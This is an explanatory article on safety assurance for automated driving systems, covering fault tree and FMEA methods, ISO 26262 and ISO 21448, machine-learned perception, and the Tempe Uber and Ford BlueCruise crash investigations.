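# Safety assurance of automated driving: causal fault analysis and machine-learned perception and planning

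## Causal fault analysis and the parts of an automated driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. Safety assurance is the work of showing that the risk from such a vehicle is acceptable, both before it goes on the road and for as long as it stays there. Car makers took most of their safety assurance methods from work on missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants. These methods are based on the idea that a dangerous event has causes in particular parts or design decisions, and that an engineer who finds those causes can remove them or keep their effects from spreading.

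This idea fits an ADS less well than it fits a missile. Much of the software that recognises pedestrians and other vehicles, and a growing share of the software that decides how to drive, is machine-learned: engineers fit it to a large set of examples instead of writing out its rules. They describe its quality mostly by its error rate on test data. Safety engineers disagree about how well methods that trace causes can handle such components, and about how much of the difficulty comes from the learning and how much from the open road, which is difficult for any driver, human or machine.

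### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although the words mean much the same in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the definitions most of them start from. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

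Suppose that a programmer reserves eight bits of memory for the distance, in metres, that a car's radar measures. Eight bits can hold whole numbers up to 255, after which the count restarts from zero. Reserving too few bits is a fault, and it lies dormant as long as no echo comes from beyond 255 metres. When a lorry 260 metres away returns an echo, the fault becomes active and the memory holds a distance of 4 metres, which is an error. The radar unit fails when it passes this distance to the braking software. The failure of one part is a fault for the next, so the braking software now has a fault that came from outside it. This fault produces a further error, a false record of an obstacle 4 metres away, and the car brakes hard although the road just ahead is clear.

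The chain can also stop before a failure occurs. The next measurement may overwrite the wrong distance before any other program reads it, or the software may discard the radar reading because it conflicts with the camera's. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error leads to a failure depends on the redundancy in the system and on whether the system ever needs the part of its state that is wrong. They also distinguish faults that an engineer can trigger at will from "elusive" faults, which are activated only by rare and intricate combinations of internal state and outside input. By their account, most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive, so software failures were already hard to reproduce before cars used machine learning.

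Engineers deal with faults by preventing them, tolerating them, removing them, and forecasting how many remain and what effects they will have. To remove faults during development, engineers first verify the system by checking it against stated conditions. If the system does not meet them, the engineers diagnose the fault, correct it, and then verify the system again, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

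### Failure mode and effects analysis

Forecasting requires a method for working out the consequences of faults in individual parts. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the older of the two main methods. The United States armed forces described such a procedure in 1949. Car makers adopted it in the 1970s, with Ford among the first, after the controversy over the safety of its Pinto.

The analysis works forward from cause to effect. A team lists the system's parts and their functions. For each part, it records the ways the part can fail, called failure modes, and for each mode the likely cause and the effects on neighbouring parts and on the whole system. It then rates how severe the effect is, how often the mode is likely to occur and how likely it is to be detected in time, and decides what to change. For a car's front camera, the team might record that a defective memory chip can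 freeze the image, so that the recognition software keeps receiving the same picture and the car does not brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road. The remedy might be a counter that has to change with every new picture.

Where failure data exist, the table can also be used to estimate the probability of system failure. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual written for NASA, works through a system of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. The crudest estimate counts any failure of either amplifier as a system failure, which gives 0.002. The FMEA separates the failures by mode. In past experience with this type of amplifier, 90 per cent of failures were in the mode "open", which does no harm as long as the other amplifier works. Another 5 per cent were short circuits, which always bring the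 system down. The last 5 per cent were spread over 28 modes that nobody has examined closely, so the analysts cautiously count all of these as critical too. Each amplifier therefore contributes 0.00005 for short circuits and 0.00005 for the other critical modes, and the two amplifiers together give 0.0002, a tenth of the crude estimate.

That sum omits the case where both amplifiers fail open at once, which makes the system fail although neither failure is critical by itself. The omission hardly matters with these figures, since the probability of this case is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. But the FMEA method considers only one fault at a time, which Stamatelatos and colleagues list among its limits. They also warn that a team that merely fills in the form has done no analysis.

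### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis (FTA) works in the other direction, and its strength is in analysing combinations of faults. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised it in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, where the unwanted event was easy to name but its possible causes were hard to identify. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of bringing astronauts to the Moon and back. NASA then avoided such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry adopted FTA sooner. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission two years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

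An analyst first sets the purpose of the study and defines the unwanted event, known as the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise defining success first and deriving the top event from it. For example, if a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to run for twelve hours, the top event is that two pumps fail to start or to keep running for that time. The analyst then sets the scope (which version of the system, in which mode, with which outside supplies) and the resolution (the level of detail at which the analysis will stop) before drawing the fault tree.

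The analyst draws a fault tree in small steps, working from each effect to its immediate causes. If no water comes out of a tap, either something has blocked the tap or no water is reaching it. In the second case, the analyst asks the same question about the next valve upstream, rather than jumping straight to a burst main in the street. At each step, a gate joins the immediate causes to their effect. Under an AND gate the effect occurs only if all the causes do, while under an OR gate any one of them is enough. The branches end in basic events, which the analysis does not break down further. Every event in the tree either occurs or does not occur, so a valve that opens halfway is awkward to represent. The tree includes only the routes to its one top event that the analyst judges realistic.

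(The NASA manual uses "fault" more loosely than Avižienis and colleagues do, for any unwanted state of a component, including one in which the component has correctly obeyed a wrong command. The narrower sense, fault as cause, is the one that fits the chain above.)

A very small tree is enough to show the calculation. Let the top event be that a vehicle misses an obstacle in its path. The vehicle has a camera and a radar, and either can detect the obstacle without the other, so both must fail for the obstacle to go undetected. Both draw on one power supply, and if that fails, neither works. With C for a failure of the camera, R for a failure of the radar and S for a failure of the supply, the top event T is

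T = (C AND R) OR S.

Suppose that in a given encounter with an obstacle, the camera and the radar each fail with probability 0.001, and the supply fails with probability 0.0000001. These numbers are invented.

The first result, the tree's minimal cut sets, requires no numbers. A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them would leave a combination that no longer does. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {C, R} and {S}. Because {S} has only one member, that failure alone can blind the vehicle.

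The numbers come next. If the camera and the radar fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of the two, 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The supply adds 0.1 in a million. Analysts usually just add up the cut sets:

P(T) ≈ 0.000001 + 0.0000001 = 0.0000011,

or about 1.1 in a million. Strictly, the sum counts twice the case in which both cut sets occur together, but the correction here is one in ten trillion.

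Analysts calculate importance measures to help designers choose which improvement to fund. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for two common ones. Risk reduction worth is the probability of the top event divided by what that probability would be if a given basic event never occurred. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the top event's probability changes with the basic event's probability. If the basic events are independent, it equals the top event's probability when the basic event is certain minus the top event's probability when the basic event is impossible.

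| Basic event | P(T) if it never occurs | Risk reduction worth | P(T) if it is certain | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fails | 0.1 in a million | 11 | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| Radar fails | 0.1 in a million | 11 | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| Power supply fails | 1 in a million | 1.1 | 1 | about 1 |

Either a perfect camera or a perfect radar would cut the risk by a factor of eleven, while a perfect power supply would cut it by about a tenth. Improving either sensor therefore helps most, but once one is perfect, improving the other gains nothing because the two can no longer fail together. Partial improvements follow the same pattern. A camera that fails a tenth as often lowers the total to 0.2 in a million, while a supply that fails a tenth as often lowers it only to 1.01 in a million. Yet the Birnbaum column ranks the supply first, by a factor of about a thousand.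 The supply contributes little to the risk today only because it is so reliable, and a cheaper, less reliable one would soon account for most of the risk. A designer needs both measures, the first to decide what to improve and the Birnbaum measure to decide where standards must not slip.

### ISO 26262

The car industry applies these methods within a standard, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles – Functional safety*. It was first published in 2011 for passenger cars, and the 2018 revision extended it to all road vehicles except mopeds. It adapts IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, and covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from concept to decommissioning. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of those systems. Hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken, need a different treatment.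 The standard uses the chain of fault, error and failure in nearly the form that Avižienis and colleagues gave it.

The work starts with a list of hazardous events, each combining a hazard with a driving situation. Engineers grade every event on how severe the injuries could be (severity, S0 to S3), how common the situation is (exposure, E0 to E4), and how likely a typical driver is to avert the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). Together, the grades determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. An event with the highest grade on all three scales, such as a fatal and uncontrollable event in a common driving situation, is ASIL D. Each step down on one scale lowers the level by one, so the same event in very rare conditions is ASIL A. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Failing to brake for an obstacle at speed would get the top grade for severity and, in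 a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, presumably for controllability.

The engineers then set a safety goal for every hazardous event and give the goal the same level as the event. They break each goal down into requirements for particular hardware and software, and these requirements normally keep the goal's level. An engineer may lower a requirement's level by dividing the requirement between redundant components, but only if the components are sufficiently independent.

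ISO 26262 treats random hardware faults differently from systematic faults. Random hardware faults have causes such as wear, heat and radiation. Nobody can predict when a given chip will fail, but large numbers of chips fail at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can use that rate in an FMEA or a fault tree and add devices that detect the failure or limit its effects. The standard has one metric for faults that can violate a safety goal by themselves and another for latent faults, which stay hidden until a second fault occurs.

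Systematic faults, such as the eight-bit distance, are mistakes in specification, design or production. Every copy of the radar contains this fault and will go wrong in the same conditions, so a failure rate like the one for chips that wear out does not describe it. The standard addresses systematic faults through disciplined development: explicit safety requirements, reviews and tests of each work product, version and change control, evidence that the software tools are trustworthy, and tracing of each detected defect to its source. The higher the ASIL, the more of this discipline the standard requires. A software auditor therefore examines how the engineers worked, while a hardware auditor also examines calculated failure rates.

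### From sensors to steering

The textbook ADS is a chain of five stages that repeats many times a second. The first stage is the sensors. Cameras supply images, radar measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, and lidar, which many vehicles also carry, measures distance with laser pulses. Perception turns this raw data into a description of the surroundings, such as the position and speed of a cyclist, the position of a parked van, and a red light ahead. Prediction estimates where other road users will go in the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning chooses what the vehicle should do, from the manoeuvre (wait, overtake, pull in) down to an exact path and speed. Control translates the path into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The chain has to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set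 of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for.

The stages depend on each other as the chain of faults and failures describes. If perception does not report a van, the van has no predicted path, and the planner may route the vehicle straight into it. Designers therefore usually build redundancy into the early stages. The perception system that Gansch and colleagues use as their example is typical in outline, although its data are invented. It has two sensors that work on different physical principles, each with its own recognition software, and a fusion step that merges the two results. They measure its quality by the rate of false negatives, which are relevant objects that the system does not report.

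Perception in an ADS now mainly uses neural networks, and developers increasingly use them for prediction and planning too. Some developers use an end-to-end driving model, a single trained model that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands without separate programs for the stages in between.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or more. To train one for perception, developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, vehicles and signs. The network starts with arbitrary weights, so its first answers are poor. A formula called the loss expresses as a single number how far the answers are from the marks. The training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over the whole collection many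 times, until the loss stops falling. Planning models can learn the same way from recordings of human driving, with the driver's path in place of the marks.

Developers test the network on images kept out of its training and count its mistakes. If these images contain 10,000 pedestrians and the network detects 9,900 of them, its false negative rate on that test is 1 per cent. If the rate is too high, developers can collect more examples, alter the network's design or change the loss, and then retrain the network, which may change every weight at once.

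### Five assumptions of fault analysis

The FMEA table, the fault tree and the cycle of diagnosis and correction all rely on assumptions about the system. Engineers have long known that none of these assumptions holds perfectly, even for valves and relays, and the classic texts describe remedies for the more common exceptions. Five of the assumptions matter most for an ADS.

1. Correct behaviour is specified. A failure is a departure from correct service, and the analyst derives the top event of a fault tree from criteria of success, so someone must be able to say what correct service is. Avižienis and colleagues allow for a specification that is itself wrong. They count that as a fault too, and note that people may recognise it only after the harm is done.

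2. The probabilities of basic events can be known. The amplifier example depends on experience with that type of amplifier, and Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend extending a fault tree to the level at which the best failure data are available. For a new design they accept data from similar equipment as a way of bracketing the answer.

3. Basic events are independent. Only on this assumption may the analyst multiply 0.001 by 0.001 and arrive at one in a million. Where the analyst knows of a common cause, such as the shared power supply, the tree can show it as an event of its own.

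4. A failure can be traced to identifiable causes. The small backward steps of FTA have to end somewhere, at a blocked tap or a mistake in a line of code, and the diagnosis of a failure in service has to end at a fault that an engineer can point to.

5. Removing the cause removes the failure. The calculation that a perfect camera cuts the risk elevenfold sets one probability to zero and leaves all the others as they were. In practice engineers correct the fault and then repeat their tests, to check that the failure has gone and that the correction has not caused a new one.

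## What counts as a fault when behaviour is learned from data

A requirement for a brake can be complete. If it demands a certain pressure in the brake line within a tenth of a second of the driver pressing the pedal, an engineer can tell from any measurement whether the brake met it. Every ADS that drives in towns needs a requirement such as "detect pedestrians", but nobody can state the right answer for each image a camera might deliver. This casts doubt on the first assumption of fault analysis, that someone has specified correct behaviour, even before anything goes wrong.

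### Specifying a pedestrian

Adding detail to the requirement helps up to a point. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists what "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many wrong classifications in a row the vehicle can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Engineers can work out the distances from the car's speed and braking ability, but the characteristics are harder to specify. A definition that requires two legs and an upright posture excludes wheelchair users and people who have fallen over, while a looser one includes shop-window dummies.

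Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, discuss the suggestion that some perception tasks are "inherently unspecifiable". A vehicle that moves among people has to recognise human categories, and there is psychological evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also need examples. Partial rules are still useful, even though they don't amount to a definition. For instance, no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, so the software can discard any pedestrian detection above that height.

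Developers of neural networks train them on a collection of labelled images, which takes the place of the specification used for ordinary software. It is a poor substitute in some respects. The collection is always incomplete, and even a fair sample of what cars meet on the road may contain few dangerous situations, because those are rare. Developers also cannot verify a network against its own training images, because training has already made it agree with them as far as it can. They need to compare it with the intended behaviour, which nobody has written down.

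Safety engineers call this problem the semantic gap, meaning the gap between what the law and the public expect of a vehicle, much of which nobody has put into words, and the technical requirements that engineers can write and test. The open road widens the gap because no one can list every situation a car will meet. Machine learning widens it further because the properties of a data set replace a detailed description of the function. If nobody stated what the car should have done, it is also hard to say after an accident whose mistake it was.

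### ISO 26262 and machine learning in 2017

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers develop software using the V-model. They work down the left side of the V, from safety requirements to an architecture of components and then to the smallest units of code. They then work up the right side, testing each level against the requirements at the same level on the left. This works only if the specification at each level is complete enough to test against.

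Salay and colleagues went through the ten parts of the standard's 2011 edition, looking for places where a trained component needs different treatment from a programmed one. They found five, all in the parts on hazard analysis and software development. One was the use of training data in place of a specification. They did not think this made the V-model useless. Engineers can still state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard. They can also specify what data to collect and check the collected data against that specification. The break comes between the data and the behaviour, where a training run replaces the design that the standard expects engineers to be able to check.

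Another of the five problems was that hazards can arise without any malfunction. A driver who thinks an assistance system is smarter than it is may stop watching the road, and the standard's definition of a hazard did not cover this well. A third problem was that end-to-end driving models have no separate units to specify and test. Salay and colleagues advised that the standard should not encourage their use.

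They were less concerned about faults and failure modes. Machine learning brings new kinds of fault, in the layout of the network, the learning algorithm or the training set. But any of these raises the component's error rate, and the resulting failure is always a wrong output for some input, as it is for most software. They concluded that existing failure analysis still applies. That is correct, but an FMEA table with the single entry "wrong output" does not help an analyst decide what to change.

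Their fifth finding was that about 40 per cent of the standard's techniques for single units of code had no meaning for a trained model, such as the rule against using the same variable name for more than one purpose. The standard lists 34 of these techniques, out of 75 for software development overall. Others carried over directly, such as testing with values at the edge of the permitted range, and some could be adapted. The figure partly reflects the standard's bias towards conventional programming languages, since the researchers say the same techniques also fit badly with other mature styles of programming. They proposed that the standard should require techniques by purpose, for example "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, and leave the details open.

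Much of this has since changed. ISO 21448, a companion standard still in preparation in 2017, now covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those caused by reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adds a safety life cycle for trained models.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Its central term is "functional insufficiency", a limitation in a function's specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing is broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the environment that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

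A functional insufficiency can have the same result as the faults in ISO 26262, but its cause is different. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian because its front camera system did not report her. A memory chip may have frozen the image, which is a random hardware fault. Or a programmer may have swapped two coordinates, so that the software places people on the left of the image outside the road, which is a systematic fault. Or the chip and the code may both be in order, but the network is bad at recognising people whose head and shoulders are behind an open umbrella. This weakness is the functional insufficiency, and a pedestrian with an umbrella in the car's path is the triggering condition.

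In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the weakness is still a fault, dormant until an umbrella activates it. Like a systematic fault, it is in every copy of the software. The eight-bit distance has an exact boundary of 255 metres, which an engineer can see in the code, but the boundary of the umbrella problem is unknown. It may depend on the colour of the umbrella, the light and the angle, and engineers have to find it by trying cases.

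The distinction between systematic faults and insufficiencies is also less clear than the two standards suggest. If the requirements mentioned umbrellas but the team that collected the images forgot them, an assessor could reasonably call the omission a systematic fault in development. If nobody had thought of umbrellas, the same weakness in the same network would be an insufficiency. The classification depends on the written requirements, which the semantic gap leaves incomplete.

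Developers who follow ISO 21448 try to find as many unsafe scenarios as they can, so that fewer remain unknown, and deal with each one they find. Because some will remain unknown, they also set a numerical criterion for acceptable performance.

### Burton's causal chain and safety contract

Burton fits these terms into the chain of fault, error and failure, which begins with limitations in the training data or in the design of the model. The developers may know too little about the conditions the car will meet, those conditions may differ from the ones in the data, or people may be unable to check enough of the model's outputs. These limitations cause insufficiencies in the trained model. When an input contains a triggering condition, an insufficiency produces an erroneous output. Further software may then catch the error by suppressing outputs for inputs that look unlike the training data,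 comparing the output with a second calculation, or checking that it is plausible. A safety-related failure occurs when this software does not compensate enough, so that the error can lead to an unsafe action.

In the umbrella case, the chain might start with training images that the developers took mostly in dry weather, so the network learns little about umbrellas. One wet evening it fails to detect a woman with an umbrella in ten successive images. The tracking software, which is built to bridge short gaps, keeps her last known position for three images and then drops her, so the planner receives data showing an empty road.

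This causal chain can be analysed in both traditional directions. An analyst can start from a type of insufficiency, as in an FMEA, and ask what causes it and what would stop its effects, or start from a particular failure in testing and work back to the data. Burton offers the chain as a framework and reports no experiment with it. The first link is probably the weakest, because it is a hypothesis that the dry-weather images caused the umbrella problem. Burton acknowledges that the difficulty of explaining a model's results can limit the causal analysis.

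To say when the chain has ended in a failure, Burton uses a safety contract. It does not give the correct output for each input. It requires certain guarantees whenever certain assumptions hold:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here M(i) is the output of the machine-learned system for input i. A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions about the road and the rest of the vehicle, and G(i, M(i)) means that the output meets the guarantees. For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions might be a clean lens, a lit street and a person within 50 metres who is at least half visible. The guarantee might be that the system never misses such a person in more than three successive images, in which case each input must be a short sequence of images. Guarantees can also require that small changes in lighting do not alter the output, or that the system's confidence is calibrated, so that about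 80 per cent of detections made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

The contract makes the requirement testable without defining every pedestrian, but it requires nothing when an assumption is false. A detector that misses everyone on an unlit street still satisfies the contract above. Someone must therefore show separately that the assumptions hold wherever the car drives, as Burton acknowledges.

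Nor can anyone prove the contract for every possible input. Burton replaces it with a condition on probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system meets its guarantees. The probability has to reflect how often each input occurs in the ODD. Suppose that a test contains 9,900 daylight cases, of which the detector fails 99, and 100 cases at dusk, of which it fails 20. Its failure rate on the test is 119 in 10,000, or about 1.2 per cent. If dusk makes up a tenth of the real driving, the rate on the road is 0.9 × 1 per cent plus 0.1 × 20 per cent, which is 2.9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general, because nobody knows the true distribution of inputs on public roads.

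The change from "every input" to a probability also changes what a failure is. If the contract covers every input, missing a single pedestrian who meets its assumptions is a breach, and an engineer can look for the cause. If the contract only limits the probability of a miss, no single miss can breach it. When the car hits someone, the vehicle has failed, because its users and the people around it expect it not to, but the detector may still be within its specification.

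### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental ADS, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's records. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

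| Seconds before impact | How the ADS classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
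| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system reported no sensor or other component failure during the trip. The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, and the ADS tracked something in the road until the impact. It is hard to name anything that malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. The closest candidate is the changing classification, a kind of error that trained classifiers make.

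The changing labels did so much harm because of rules that people had written. Whenever the ADS gave an object a new label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Each change therefore made Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, look like a new object with no history of movement. The designers had also made no provision for jaywalkers. The software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no expected destination. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept recognising them as pedestrians and measuring their speed, but it never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian.

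Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when the ADS detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. It could not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, and if that was not enough to avoid a collision, it would not brake hard merely to reduce the impact. When the ADS recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures gives a stopping distance of about 27 metres at the permitted limit, and about 21 metres at the deceleration that the police found the car capable of on that road. The 21-metre figure ignores the time that brakes need to reach full force, so full braking might not have avoided the collision, but it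 would have made it far less severe than the actual one, in which the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

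In ISO 21448 terms, the Tempe crash mostly involved specification insufficiencies, and the triggering condition was a person crossing a road with a bicycle where there was no crosswalk. Burton's contract leads to a similar conclusion. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, but the designers had in effect assumed that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. The assumption was false on this road, so a contract based on it would have placed no requirements on the ADS when Herzberg crossed.

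The NTSB put the operator first in its account of the probable cause, as she had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages among the contributing factors. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had changed many things at once by then, including the rule about discarded positions and the rules for emergency braking, so the company's own claim does not show which change would have saved her.

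### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a driver assistance system, not an ADS. On certain highways, it steers and keeps its distance while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must keep watching the road. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, while travelling at more than 70 miles an hour. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before the crashes.

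Part of the explanation in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is a rule much like Uber's. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, defined as one its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and braking unnecessarily on a fast road is also dangerous. The owner's manual does not mention the rule. A separate automatic emergency braking system has no such speed limit for vehicles ahead, but it acts only when the camera and radar together identify a hazard with high confidence. In San Antonio this system was switched on but never requested braking. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach the required confidence in those conditions.

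The driver-monitoring system also did what Ford had designed it to do. It warns the driver when he or she looks away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked mostly at the central screen and glanced ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Those glances reset the timer, and the car recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

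Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores's CNN report, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. But it also listed contributing causes in the San Antonio crash, where the car's systems were unable to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle, and in the Philadelphia crash, where Ford had poorly integrated speed management and the car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

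Ford's statement and the NTSB's findings can both be true. ISO 26262 covers equipment failures, and the investigators reported none. Their findings describe functional insufficiencies, at least one of which Ford knew about and had left to the driver to make up for, and drivers who relied too much on the system, which a maker could foresee. Salay and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that hazards like these can arise without a malfunction. The absence of failures in San Antonio is less certain because the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected, and with what confidence, saved nothing from the crash. Shepardson, covering the NTSB's findings, noted that the US road safety regulator still had three investigations of BlueCruise open.

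Both companies had reason to distrust their perception systems, so each wrote a rule that limited braking. Because both rules were deliberate and worked as intended, an investigator who looked only for something broken would find nothing to correct.

### The V-model and the open road

Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told a US Department of Transportation workshop in 2024 that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". He argues that when engineers work carefully down the left side of the V, they have good reason to believe the product is safe before they test it (in statistical terms, a strong prior), and the tests then confirm or refute that belief. A network trained on data has no such history of reviewed design decisions, so nearly all the confidence has to come from testing.

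Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, quote Koopman's slogan and reply that machine learning is not the only thing that breaks the V. Any vehicle on a public road will meet situations that its developers did not foresee, whether they programmed it or trained it. In their invented example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do. This stems from a gap in the specification, which did not cover hidden areas where a person might be. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area.

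This analysis does not depend on how the car works inside. The first remedy is to put hidden areas into the specification and to require that the car can respond to people who emerge from them. Machine learning becomes relevant only in the next step, which is to require that the training data contain hidden areas and that people have labelled them. Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing hazards in terms of the car's behaviour first, and asking afterwards whether the cause is a broken part, a weak sensor or a poorly trained model.

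The Tempe crash supports them. A programmed ADS with no provision for jaywalkers would have been just as dangerous, and the worst rules in the Tempe system were programmed. Salay and colleagues' argument about pedestrians also supports them. If the category is hard to define, the difficulty comes from the task, and developers turned to machine learning because they could not write the rules. Still, one invented example and one real crash do not show how much of the total risk comes from the road and how much from the learning. The two sides also disagree less than the slogan suggests. Nolte and colleagues accept that trained models bring risks of their own, but they object to blaming the models for everything.

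Broadly, the open road makes it harder for engineers to state what the vehicle should do, at the top of the V, while machine learning makes it harder to turn those statements into a working component, at the bottom. Even a perfect specification would not remove the difficulties at the bottom, because a trained model contains no design that a reviewer can read. Ford's rule about stationary vehicles can be written in one sentence, and anyone who saw it could have questioned it before the crashes. If a network had learned the same behaviour from recordings of human driving, there would be no such sentence to review. Engineers would have discovered the behaviour only by testing the car against stopped vehicles at high speed, which they would have needed a reason to do.

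Test results also generalise less well for a trained model. Nolte and colleagues point out that a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output, so a correct answer for one image is weak evidence about a similar one. Salay and colleagues note that a second training run on the same data can produce a different model, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Ordinary software is also released with mistakes in it, but its developers remove the ones they find, whereas the developers of a perception network accept a measured error rate when they release it. If the network then misses a pedestrian, the miss may have a cause they can correct, or it may be one of the errors they had already accepted.

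## What error rates and crash statistics can and cannot show

The second assumption of fault analysis is that engineers can know how likely each basic event is. The small fault tree for a missed obstacle gave the camera a failure probability of 0.001 per encounter. If the weak point is a chip, engineers can get this probability from the service records of thousands of similar chips. If it is the recognition network, they have to estimate the probability from a test on labelled images, and the result depends on which images they chose. They can also count the crashes of whole vehicles, now that one robotaxi fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

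### Average loss and harm

Machine-learning engineers train and judge most models by their average loss. Let h be the model, x an input such as an image, y the correct answer, and L(h(x), y) the loss for that input. Engineers would like to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over everything the model will meet:

R(h) = E[L(h(x), y)].

Nobody can calculate this, because nobody knows the probability of every input. Engineers therefore minimise the average loss over m examples instead, a method known as empirical risk minimisation:

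R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)].

A model's average loss on its training examples understates its risk, so developers estimate the risk from examples they held out of training. If the held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs on the road, the average loss on them approaches the true risk as their number grows. Under that condition, a network that misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians very probably has a true miss rate between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent.

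Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argues that a low average loss is not the same as safety. Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Risk means the probabilities are known, so one can calculate the expected harm, while epistemic uncertainty means they are unknown for lack of knowledge that is obtainable in principle. Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, but Varshney distinguishes risk from epistemic uncertainty. Empirical risk minimisation does not reduce epistemic uncertainty.

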